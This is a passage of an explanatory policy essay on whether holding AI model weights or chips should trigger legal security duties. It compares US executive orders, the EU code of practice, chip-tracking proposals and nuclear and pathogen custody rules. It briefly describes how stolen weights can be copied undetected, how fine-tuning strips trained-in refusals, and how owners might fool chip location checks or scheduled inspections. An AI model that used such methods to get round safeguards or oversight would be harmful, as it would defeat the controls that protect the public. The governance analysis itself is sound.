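# Possession and control as triggers for AI safety obligations

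## Model weights and the parts of a legal trigger

In AI safety law, a trigger is a fact or event that places a person under a legal duty, such as guarding a model against theft or reporting accidents with it. Possession is one of the oldest triggers in law. A person who has a dangerous thing in their power must look after it, even if they neither made it nor own it. Much of the law on nuclear material works this way, as do parts of the law on controlled drugs, goods left in another person's care and exported technology. Applied to AI, this trigger would put duties on whoever holds a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that becomes the trained model when run on suitable chips. This is difficult because anyone with access to the file can easily copy it, which is impossible with uranium.

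### Weights, copies and the running system

A language model's weights are a file of numbers that the model uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a question. During training, software adjusts these numbers over a huge set of examples to improve the outputs, so their final values contain what the model has learned. According to NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, those values determine how the model behaves.

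The file does nothing until someone loads it into the memory of specialised chips, along with software that carries out the calculation in the right order (the model's architecture), and feeds it inputs. A developer that sells access usually adds more around the model, such as filters that block some requests and logs of who asked for what. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the abilities and risks of AI systems come increasingly from the surrounding software and the computing power used to run them, as well as from the models themselves. Someone who takes the weights gets the refusals that the developer trained into them, but not the developer's filters and logs. NTIA notes that people who have the weights can remove such trained-in safeguards by training the model a little further.

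RAND (2024), a US research organisation, studied how developers could protect weights and listed only two other things a thief would need. One is the architecture, a small piece of information that many employees know and that a thief might be able to infer from the weights. The other is computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), while training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reportedly cost $78 million. Those prices are old, but the gap between them explains why the weights are worth stealing.

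Copying model weights leaves the original intact, and SecurityWeek warns that an advanced intruder could break in, take a copy and leave without the owner ever knowing. Catching the thief doesn't help much, because recovering one copy doesn't show how many others exist. In 2024, RAND counted at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had already leaked and could not be recovered.

A developer that deliberately publishes its weights for anyone to download (open weights) also cannot undo the release. It can ask a website to take the weights down, but people who already have the file can keep sharing it. NTIA cites the French company Mistral, which released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

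### A one-terabyte model

A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A network link that carries 10 gigabits per second can transfer its eight trillion bits in a little over 13 minutes, while a link a hundred times slower takes about 22 hours. RAND treats the large size of frontier models as a help to the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice or block.

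Running the model takes more equipment than moving it. The chips must hold all the weights in fast memory, plus some working space for the text being processed, which together take more than a terabyte. One standard board from the chipmaker AMD carries eight accelerators (chips built for this kind of calculation) with 192 GB of memory each, or 1,536 GB in total. That is enough for the weights, with about 500 GB to spare, so the holder needs to buy or rent only one server.

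Real models come close to this. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights at one byte each. vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, has a guide called *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* that lists 16 of Nvidia's H800 chips as the smallest practical set for long texts. Those chips have less memory than AMD's. A holder can shrink the file by rounding off the weights, usually with some loss of quality, so a law that defined dangerous files by their size in gigabytes would be easy to get around. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* covers a later version at half a byte per weight, which fits on eight H200 chips. A thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Nvidia releases Kimi K2.5 NVFP4! (1T, 591GB)*, lists another trillion-weight version at 591 GB.

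By 2026 a terabyte was no longer especially large. Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* called Moonshot's next model the largest yet released with open weights. AMD (2026) measured it at 2.78 trillion weights in a 1.56-terabyte file and ran it on eight newer accelerators. The file would cross the same 10-gigabit link in about 21 minutes. Each fragment of text passes through only about 103 billion of the weights, but the next fragment may use different ones, so nearly the whole file has to stay in memory.

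### Possession, ownership, control and remote access

Someone can "have" a car in several senses. Suppose a leasing company owns a car, and the driver who leases it has left it at a repair garage for a week. The garage keeps the car behind a locked door. It has possession because the car is in its power and it intends to keep others away from it. The driver still has control, deciding what the mechanics may do and when they must stop. The driver's son has remote access. He cannot touch the car, but he can switch on the heating from school with the carmaker's phone app. A rule about locking the door would be useful only if it applied to the garage.

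Suppose a developer trains the one-terabyte model and places a copy with a cloud host, and a hospital pays to use it to summarise patient records. The developer owns the model, at least in the sense that contracts and intellectual property law give it the rights. The host possesses the copy on its machines. The hospital has remote access. It sends text over a network and gets text back, and the weights never reach its computers. Control is split between the developer, which chooses which version to offer, and the host, which can switch the machines off.

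Amazon's cloud business runs a service much like this. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter. A developer can therefore own a model but be unable to reach the copy that serves its customers. AWS's *Design AI responsibly with built-in safety and guardrails* states that when a customer pays for further training on its own data, Amazon makes another, private version of the model for that customer. If the hospital did this with its records, the host would hold a file made for the hospital from the developer's model.

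The comparison with the car fails at one point. A driver who leaves a car at the garage no longer has it, whereas a developer that sends weights to a host still has its own. Possession of a car moves from hand to hand, and possession of weights multiplies. Each holder has the whole thing, and can shut others out of its own copy but not out of anyone else's. (Whether courts would accept that a person can possess a file at all is a separate legal question.)

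More parties may also be involved than a developer, a host and a user. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, was broken into twice in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that the first intruder used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts and, in a few of them, reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reported that the second intruder came in through the cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's development machines. One affected customer, the software firm Notion, had been using Fireworks to run open-weight models inside its own product, so a Notion user who typed a question could have been using a model on the machines of a company they had never heard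 of. The customers with unfinished models at Fireworks presumably owned them but could not secure the machines that held them.

### The parts of a trigger

Anyone drafting a trigger must specify five things: what is regulated, the event that triggers the duty, the duty-bearer (the person or company that has the duty), the threshold, and when the duty ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers most of these. They define a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The table compares their rule with a hypothetical one for holders of weights.

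| Part | Spending rule (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Imaginary holding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Thing regulated | Research and development of general-purpose AI | Weights of models above a set level of capability |
| Event | Spending money on it, or planning to | Coming to hold a copy |
| Duty-bearer | Whoever spends the money | Whoever holds the copy, including people who trained nothing |
| Threshold | $1 billion in a calendar year | One complete copy |
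| End of the duty | A year in which neither last year's spending nor this year's plan exceeds $1 billion | Deletion of the holder's last copy |

A threshold is hard to set for a rule based on holding model weights. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple comparison between some quantity and a set value, with closer scrutiny for those above it. A law on uranium can count grams, but weights cannot be measured out like this, since a single copy gives its holder everything the model can do. The law instead has to define which models' weights count. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the legal research institute LawAI, lists technical inputs, capability measures and deployment setting among the elements such a definition might use. A possession rule therefore still needs some test of the kind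 that rival rules use on their own.

The definition also has to account for different versions of a model. Training produces partly finished models, like those at Fireworks, and holders later make versions by rounding the weights or training the model further. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators may want different obligations for the original developer and for a company that later modifies the model.

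The same report covers when each quantity can first be measured. A developer can estimate training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, before training begins. Test results are available only once the model exists, and data on its effects only after people use it. Rules about training data are hard to enforce against a developer that learns only after release that they applied to it. By this reasoning, possession of a finished model begins too late to trigger duties about training, but early enough to trigger duties about securing the model. Possession is also hard to verify, because an outsider has no easy way to see a file on a private disk. Bommasani and colleagues warn, from experience with an earlier AI rule in New York, that a law can miss its aim when companies alone decide whether it covers them.

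The spending rule and the holding rule would end the duty at different times. Under the spending rule, a company that spent $2 billion in 2027 and nothing afterwards would stop being covered at the start of 2029, even if its weights were still on its servers. Under the holding rule, it would be covered until it had deleted every copy, including backups. Sending the weights to somebody else would make the recipient a holder too, without releasing the company. Publication is a harder case. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public, but if publication ended the duty, a developer could escape it by publishing.

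### The trigger and the content of the duty

A trigger determines who has a duty, and the duty's content is what they must do. Tax law, for example, applies to people based on their income and requires many of them to keep records for years. Custody rules impose similar requirements, but having receipts does not bring anyone under the tax rule.

AI laws can mix the two in the same way. Ball and Ramakrishnan would select companies by spending, but they want the resulting rules to cover custody as well as training and deployment. They worry, for example, about developers that guard valuable algorithms badly or do not vet new employees. They also mention the reverse, where a property of one model brings a company under the law and the duties cover the company's risky activities in general. In the hospital example, a law requiring companies that spend $1 billion on AI research to secure model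 weights would bind the developer if it spent that much. It would not bind the host, which has a full copy of the weights on its machines, unless the host also spent that much on its own AI research. A custody duty in a statute therefore does not prove that possession is the trigger. A legislature could also select people because they hold weights and require something else of them, such as testing the model before they run it.

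There are four main positions on who should have legal duties. The first is that anyone with a copy of dangerous weights should be responsible for that copy. The second puts the duties on those who make a powerful model, usually measured by training compute, which the think tank Third Way describes as the most common way for laws to define frontier models. The third starts the duties at deployment, when a developer makes its model available to users outside the company. The fourth bases them on the size of the company, which Ball and Ramakrishnan would measure by its AI budget.

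## The case for duties on whoever holds weights or chips

One argument for regulating holders is that a company with a copy of the weights can run the model, remove its refusals or leave the file on a badly secured server, whatever the developer intended. Suppose a developer goes bankrupt and a bank takes over its servers. The company that trained the model is gone, nobody is offering the model to the public, and the bank has never spent anything on AI research. Rules triggered by training, deployment or research spending might apply to no one, even though the bank has a complete frontier model in a storage room. A duty on holders would apply to the bank as soon as it took the servers.

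Such a duty also falls on someone able to carry it out. In the earlier hospital example, only the host could secure the machines that served the developer's customers.

Supporters also assume that few places hold the strongest models. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules could concentrate on "5-10 of the biggest companies in the world". The US Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies had models or computing clusters above its reporting thresholds (Federal Register, 2024). The EU code's drafters similarly assumed about 5 to 15 companies when writing the code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But these are mostly counts of companies that train models. A rule for holders would also cover hosts, contractors and anyone else with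 a copy, and a single developer may keep copies in many data centres. The assumption that there are few holders also works only for models that developers keep private.

The last part of the argument is about timing, because a model may be stolen before its developer deploys it. Belfield points out that governments used to learn about a new frontier model only when the developer announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. If officials know who holds the weights, they can check the locks, access records and staff vetting before the model is released.

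Belfield would still use training compute to select companies. He wants them to report on how they protect their weights, followed by stricter security requirements and data centre inspections. His proposal therefore supports custody duties more than it supports using possession as the only trigger.

### Executive Order 14110

The United States came closest to a possession trigger in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The order mentions possession in two places (Federal Register, 2023).

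One clause required the Commerce Department to collect reports on "the ownership and possession of the model weights" of powerful models and on the measures that protected those weights. It applied only to companies that were developing such a model or showed an intent to, so possessing the weights did not by itself trigger the duty to report. The bank in the example above would not have had to report, and neither would a cloud host that had trained nothing.

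The other clause required any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. Possession alone was enough, so the order did contain a true possession trigger, but for chips.

Until Commerce set its own definitions, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. It covered a cluster if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of that period, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so about 100,000 of them would reach the threshold.

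The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed developers in January 2024, then proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register that September. Anyone in the United States, and any US citizen or company, would have had to notify the bureau every quarter if they were conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would have replied with questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal also raised the network speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre.

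Possession of weights appeared only in the list of topics for those questions. Read literally, the list applied to everyone who sent a notice, so a cloud host that reported a new cluster might have had to answer questions about other companies' weights on its machines. But the bureau's explanation of the rule ties the questions about weights to companies that develop models.

Even for clusters, the draft was closer to an acquisition trigger than a possession trigger. A company comes into possession of a cluster once, and if it then had nothing new to report, it would have confirmed this for seven quarters in a row and stopped, apparently even if it still had the cluster. A custody duty would normally last for as long as the company held the cluster.

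The Defense Production Act also authorises inspections of company records and premises, which supporters of custody duties would want. The bureau never used that power under this rule. LawAI expected the reporting requirements to survive unless the next administration scrapped them. The rule was still only a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Three days later, he ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

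*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers the episode a useful precedent because it showed that governments can administer reporting based on computing power. The episode did not show whether a company with something to hide would file complete and accurate reports.

### How well a holder must guard weights

A duty to protect weights needs a standard of protection. In a 2024 study, RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and SL5 should stop those states' top-priority operations.

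These levels would suit a possession rule because they do not depend on the holder's business. A legislature could require SL3 for a certain class of model and apply it to the developer, the host and the bank alike. The higher levels would probably rule out most holders. Belfield expects that even leading developers may need help from their country's intelligence and security agencies to withstand attacks by states.

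Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had yet reached SL3. That assessment is too old to describe the leading developers in 2026, and more recent evidence is patchy. The break-ins at Fireworks AI show that at least one large host was still vulnerable in October 2026. They are weak evidence about security at the largest developers, which have more money to spend on it and, in Europe, a legal duty to provide it.

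### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Providers can sign the code or show in some other way that they comply.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) includes duties to guard model weights, but these are triggered by training compute rather than by possession. Its safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

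ASIS, an association for security professionals, explains that providers must protect both the model and their physical infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. The measures depend on a stated "Security Goal", according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). They include blocking unauthorised network access, protecting the weights of unreleased models and guarding against insiders. Tying the measures to a goal resembles RAND's approach, in which the security needed depends on which attacker it is meant to stop.

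These protections must last until the provider publicly releases the model or decommissions it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). "Release" here presumably means publishing the weights, since the weights of a model that customers can use only over a network are still worth stealing. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, although providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

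A cloud host that keeps a copy of someone else's model has no duties of its own under the chapter. The developer has to make sure the host protects the copy, most likely through their contract. If the host sells an old drive without wiping it, the buyer has no duty under the code either.

A separate commitment in the code allows a signatory to publish weights only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. A rule based only on custody would need a similar condition, or holders could escape their duties by publishing the weights.

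### Chips as the thing to count

Chips avoid several of these problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligent AI, proposes regulating AI mainly through hardware. It explains in the *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty that software is "considerably harder to monitor and regulate than nukes". Belfield makes a similar case, citing "the sheer physicality, scarcity and cost" of frontier training.

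An inspector can check a company's chips against the number it received. If the company received 10,000 chips, and the inspector finds 9,700 in its data centre and proof that it destroyed another 100, the company has to explain where the other 200 are. The inspector cannot check weights this way, because nobody knows how many copies there should be. Also, once a buyer receives chips, the seller no longer has them, so the duty can pass from the seller to the buyer.

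Holders of AI chips cannot make more of them, and only a few companies can. According to MIRI, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each type of equipment on the international control list for nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59. A regulator could therefore start its records at the factory, before chips spread to thousands of buyers.

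Weights are useless without chips, so a government that cannot count the copies of a dangerous model might still be able to count the chips that could run it or train a better one. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, tracking who has it, and using random audits to check.

MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, would require governments to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 H100 chips) into a monitored facility. MIRI put the cost of that much hardware at roughly $500,000 in 2025 and compared it to a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. The threshold is about 6,000 times lower than the one for clusters in Executive Order 14110. International inspectors would also oversee the transfer and destruction of chips. The treaty would bind governments, initially those of the United States and China,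 which would then have to impose duties on chip owners.

Possession is only one of the draft's triggers. It would also require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24.

The treaty would apply to chips that people already own as well as to new ones. The full proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), argues that old chips are worth finding even if new ones soon far outnumber them, because "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips". It also rejects voluntary registration, because some owners would refuse and neither government would trust the other's figures.

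### Finding the chips and checking their use

In the United States, the proposal closest to becoming law is narrower. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips, mainly to stop smuggling to China. Export triggers the requirement, so a company that bought chips and used them in the United States would have no obligations under the act.

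The bill allows several methods, including site inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the association, seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, recalled Nvidia's staff reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's staff put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

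By mid-November 2026, Congress was considering adding the bill to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version that a House committee passed in March for giving Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement, and for describing inspections as "periodic" without requiring them to be unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about inspections is practical. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can bring its missing chips back for the day or borrow someone else's.

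Signal-based location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without a device near the server that can answer for it. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

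Ansari rated 20 hardware measures by how close they were to use in April 2026. Those that count and locate chips scored much better than those that record or limit what the chips do.

| Measure | What it offers a regulator | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | A count of the chips and a check for tampering | Usable now |
| Chip registry | A record of each chip from factory to destruction | Near-term |
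| Location checks by software | Evidence that a chip is near a trusted server | Near-term |
| Metering on the chip | A count of the operations it has performed | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches in the chip | A way to stop a chip whose licence has lapsed | Needs research and development |

Metering might take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough to matter. If work began in 2026, regulators could rely on it between 2031 and 2034. In the meantime, they could look for signs of training in power consumption and network traffic. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but Ansari found no systematic tests against owners who disguise their work.

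The case is stronger for simple custody duties, such as registering chips, reporting transfers and admitting inspectors, than for rules that rely on controls built into the chip. MIRI's proposal also treats physical access as essential. Owners could defeat remote checks by refusing to update a chip's built-in software, and inspectors could do nothing about it if they didn't know where the chip was.

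Counting chips does less to stop someone from running an existing model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of fast memory in total, enough for the one-terabyte model described earlier. A thief could therefore run stolen weights on a cluster within MIRI's limit. MIRI acknowledges that its proposal focuses on training and that controls on running models would have to be more invasive.

The limit would also have to fall over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop below a single H100 within three years to give the same protection. By MIRI's figures, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so after roughly four or five years the rule would cover ordinary home computers. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor those and thinks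 it would be wrong to try. Its draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training, and this restriction would apply even to people who hold no controlled chips.

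## Custody rules for nuclear material, pathogens and hazardous waste

For decades, US law has put duties on people who hold dangerous materials. The rules for nuclear material, the most dangerous germs and toxins, and hazardous waste are especially useful for comparison with AI. Of these, germs are most like model weights, because anyone with a live sample can grow more.

### Who needs a licence for nuclear material

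Under US federal licensing rules (eCFR), nobody may own, receive, possess, use or transfer "special nuclear material" without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The term covers plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium.

In practice, possession is the main trigger for regulation of enriched uranium by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC rules give everybody a general licence to own any quantity without applying, but that licence does not let the owner take delivery. An investment fund could hold title to a tonne of enriched uranium and never deal with the NRC, but the plant that stored it would need a specific licence, which the NRC issues to a named applicant.

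Ordinary carriers, warehouses and the US Postal Service need no licence while they move nuclear material for someone else, although carriers of the most dangerous quantities come under separate security rules. The licensing rules mostly cover civilian plants, because the Defense Department is exempt for material it holds at the president's direction, as are Energy Department contractors who work on weapons.

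A holder's duties grow with the quantity of special nuclear material it has. Reporting starts at one gram, and eCFR's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* sets three tiers above that. The table lists the amount that puts a holder in each tier if it has only one kind of material.

| Tier | Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more | Plutonium or uranium-233 | Uranium-235 in less enriched uranium |
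|---|---|---|---|
| Low strategic significance | More than 15 g | More than 15 g | More than 1 kg if enriched to 10–20%; at least 10 kg if enriched to less than 10% |
| Moderate strategic significance | More than 1 kg | More than 500 g | At least 10 kg if enriched to 10–20% |
| Formula quantity | At least 5 kg | At least 2 kg | Does not count |

The top tier takes its name from the formula that defines it:

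weighted grams = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

A holder with 5,000 weighted grams or more has a formula quantity. Plutonium and uranium-233 are weighted more heavily because a weapon needs less of them. For example, a site with 3,000 grams of uranium-235, in highly enriched uranium, and 900 grams of plutonium has 3,000 + 2.5 × 900 = 5,250 weighted grams. This puts the site in the top tier, although either material alone would leave it in the middle one.

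Fresh fuel for ordinary power reactors is usually enriched to less than 5 percent, so it adds nothing to the total, however many tonnes a company has. The tiers therefore depend on both the amount of material and how useful it would be for making a bomb.

### What the holder must do

Anyone licensed to hold a gram or more must tell the NRC within one hour of discovering a loss, a theft or an attempted theft. A holder with more than 350 grams must also measure its whole stock at least once a year. A new licensee in the top tier must at first take inventory every two months, and can switch to every six months only when the NRC is satisfied with the results.

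A theft of bomb material could otherwise go undiscovered for six months, so top-tier plants also have to monitor the material as it moves through production. Their tests must have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting a sudden loss of five weighted kilograms. They must detect such a loss within three working days if one person could carry the material away unnoticed.

The rules also guard against theft by plant employees. Accounting must be independent of production, so that the people who process uranium do not also decide how much of it should be there. In the top tier, the system must be able to detect false records made by any single employee, however senior, and collusion between a member of the accounting staff and someone with responsibilities in both accounting and physical security.

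A holder can transfer its duty only to someone who is allowed to take the material. eCFR's *Transfer of special nuclear material* requires the sender to check, before shipping, that the recipient's licence covers the type, form and quantity of material. The sender usually does this by reading a copy of the licence or getting a written certificate. In an emergency, it can accept the recipient's spoken assurance, as long as written confirmation follows within ten days.

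The sender then reports the transfer by the end of the next working day, and the recipient reports it within ten days of delivery. If a shipment disappears on the way, the sender's report has no matching report from the recipient. Under the general record-keeping rules in eCFR, a holder keeps its receipt records for as long as it has the material and for three years afterwards.

### How the accounts reveal a loss

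The central calculation compares what a plant should have with what it finds. The plant starts with its opening stock, adds everything that came in and subtracts everything that went out. The result is the book inventory. It then measures what is actually there and subtracts that:

inventory difference = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

Suppose a top-tier plant starts a six-month period with 100 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, so it should have 110 kg. Its staff measure 109.2 kg, so the inventory difference is 0.8 kg. A positive difference implies a loss.

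A difference of 0.8 kg can arise without theft, because scales and chemical tests have errors and some uranium sticks to the inside of pipes. The plant estimates the standard error of the difference, which is roughly how far measurement errors alone would typically push it from zero. The rules require a plant of this size to keep that error below about 0.28 kg, or 0.1 percent of all the material in the calculation. The plant must investigate any difference larger than both 0.3 kg and three times the standard error. If the standard error is 0.2 kg, the second limit is 0.6 kg, so the plant must investigate a difference of 0.8 kg.

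A smaller theft might go undetected. If an employee had taken 0.5 kg, the difference would on average be 0.5 kg, with about a 69 percent chance of staying under the limit, assuming normally distributed errors. But stealing 5 kg at this rate would take ten inventory periods, or five years, and the chance of passing all ten inventories would be only about 2.5 percent if the errors in each were independent. NRC's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* accordingly calls physical inventories the most reliable way to detect losses spread over a long time.

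A difference of zero between recorded and measured material does not prove that everything is there, because an error in one direction can hide a theft. The test is much stricter at a site that only stores sealed items, because staff can count them. The difference there should be exactly zero, and a single missing item is a serious problem. If a processing plant has a very large difference that it cannot explain, the NRC requires it to shut down, clean out its equipment and measure everything again.

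In the best-known American failure, auditors in 1965 could not account for roughly 90 kg of highly enriched uranium at a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The current accounting rules came later, in 1985. People still dispute whether someone diverted the uranium to Israel or the plant lost it in its floors, pipes and waste, and the accounts could not settle the question. Accounting of this kind mainly reveals that material is missing, so guards are still needed to prevent theft and investigators to find out where the material went.

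The NRC now inspects each plant's accounting system roughly once or twice a year. In June 2026 it proposed broad changes to its licensing rules, which NRC's *Modernizing Materials Licensing* describes as "deregulatory in nature". According to Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026), the changes include a simpler way to license plants that reprocess spent fuel. The accounting rules are not on the list of regulations to be amended, but they could come to cover more material, since conventional reprocessing separates out plutonium.

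### Registration and vetting for dangerous germs

The US health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates germs and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. Its list of "select agents" includes the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and foot-and-mouth disease, as well as the toxin ricin.

The rules cover live pathogens in any quantity, because a laboratory can grow many vials from one. Toxins cannot reproduce, so the rules exempt small amounts, such as up to a gram of ricin under one lead researcher's control.

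Any organisation that wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must register first. By the end of 2024, 230 had done so. A hospital laboratory that identifies a listed agent does not have to register if it reports the find and, within seven days, destroys the agent or transfers it to a registered laboratory. Hospitals get this exemption because they cannot know in advance what a patient's sample contains.

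The organisation must register, and the FBI also checks the records of each person who wants access. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and the FBI identified 18 people whom the law bars from access, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. At the end of that year, 8,902 people had approval. Such checks can keep out people with a disqualifying record, but they are less useful against a trusted scientist who has none. The FBI concluded that such a person, a researcher at an army laboratory, had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

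The laboratory must also keep an inventory of samples in long-term storage and records of who used them. Checking the inventory would reveal a missing vial, but not the theft of a single drop, from which someone could grow as much of the pathogen as they wanted. That may be one reason the rules place so much emphasis on vetting people, which does not depend on detecting a theft.

Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release immediately and get permission before each transfer. The Federal Select Agent Program approved 231 transfers in 2024, including 53 imports, and laboratories completed 188 transfers that year. A laboratory's duties as a holder end once it has destroyed or transferred all its samples and withdrawn its registration. Three organisations withdrew in 2024 because they no longer needed to hold or use the agents.

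### The molecule and the sequence

The genetic material of some viruses is enough to produce the virus itself, so the list in eCFR includes nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) that can produce infectious forms of a listed virus. It also includes artificial nucleic acids that carry the instructions for the toxic form of a listed toxin, if a cell or a laboratory process could use them to make the toxin. Someone who built such a molecule from scratch would come under the rules even if they had never had a sample of the natural germ.

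These provisions apply to physical molecules but not to the genetic information they contain. Eastern equine encephalitis virus, for example, is a listed virus with a genome of about 11,700 letters, which would fill about four printed pages. The full sequence is in public databases, and anyone can download or share it without registering. But if they had a laboratory make the complete RNA, which can start an infection when put into cells, both they and the laboratory would need to be registered before holding it.

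This is a useful precedent for AI because the dangerous thing existed both as an object and as a text, and Congress and the two departments attached the custody duty to the object. That choice made practical sense because the sequences were already public, and guarding one copy of a public text achieves nothing, much as RAND saw no value in securing copies of a model that anyone could download. Someone with the sequence also still needs equipment and skill to obtain the molecule and work with it safely.

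Model weights are information, like a genetic sequence, which counts against regulating them like a stored pathogen. But weights are much closer to usable than a sequence is, since anyone with the file needs little more than a rented server to run them. Guarding private weights can also do some good because they are still secret. The select agent rules therefore give a stronger reason to leave published weights out of a custody regime than to leave out weights that a developer has kept private.

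### How well the germ rules have worked

According to HHS and USDA, the two departments that run the programme, laboratories made 83 reports of theft, loss or release from February 2003 to the end of 2006. Investigators confirmed five releases but no thefts or losses.

The official report for 2018, which the advocacy group Judicial Watch published, counted eight losses and 193 releases. The FBI found no sign of crime in the losses, and none of the releases made anyone ill. Reports rose from 83 in almost four years to about 200 in 2018, but this does not show that laboratories had become more careless. A "release" includes an occupational exposure, which the eCFR defines broadly enough to cover reasonably anticipated contact with skin or eyes. Of the 193 release reports, 127 came from unregistered organisations, probably in large part hospital laboratories that had handled a germ before they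 knew what it was.

In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections. It suspended no registrations, but referred 14 matters to the FBI for possible investigation. The programme says that none of the year's few incidents led to a significant risk to public health or agriculture. It also reports no deaths among laboratory workers, and no known illness among the public, from work in regulated laboratories since 2003. These findings are good evidence about accidents in registered laboratories but weaker evidence about theft, since a thief who took a drop from a vial would not appear in any of the counts.

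The clearest failures involve people who did not know what they had. Since 2003, officials have recorded at least 100 discoveries of listed agents at places not registered to hold them. In 2014, for example, workers clearing out a storage room on a government research campus in Maryland found vials of smallpox from the 1950s.

A year later the Defense Department discovered that an army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for more than a decade. The laboratory had irradiated the spores and believed they were dead. The rules don't cover dead anthrax, so nearly 200 laboratories received what they thought was an unregulated sample. A rule that depends on possession works badly when holders are wrong about what they have. The same could happen with model weights if a company stored a customer's files without knowing that one of them was a frontier model.

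### Following hazardous waste with a manifest

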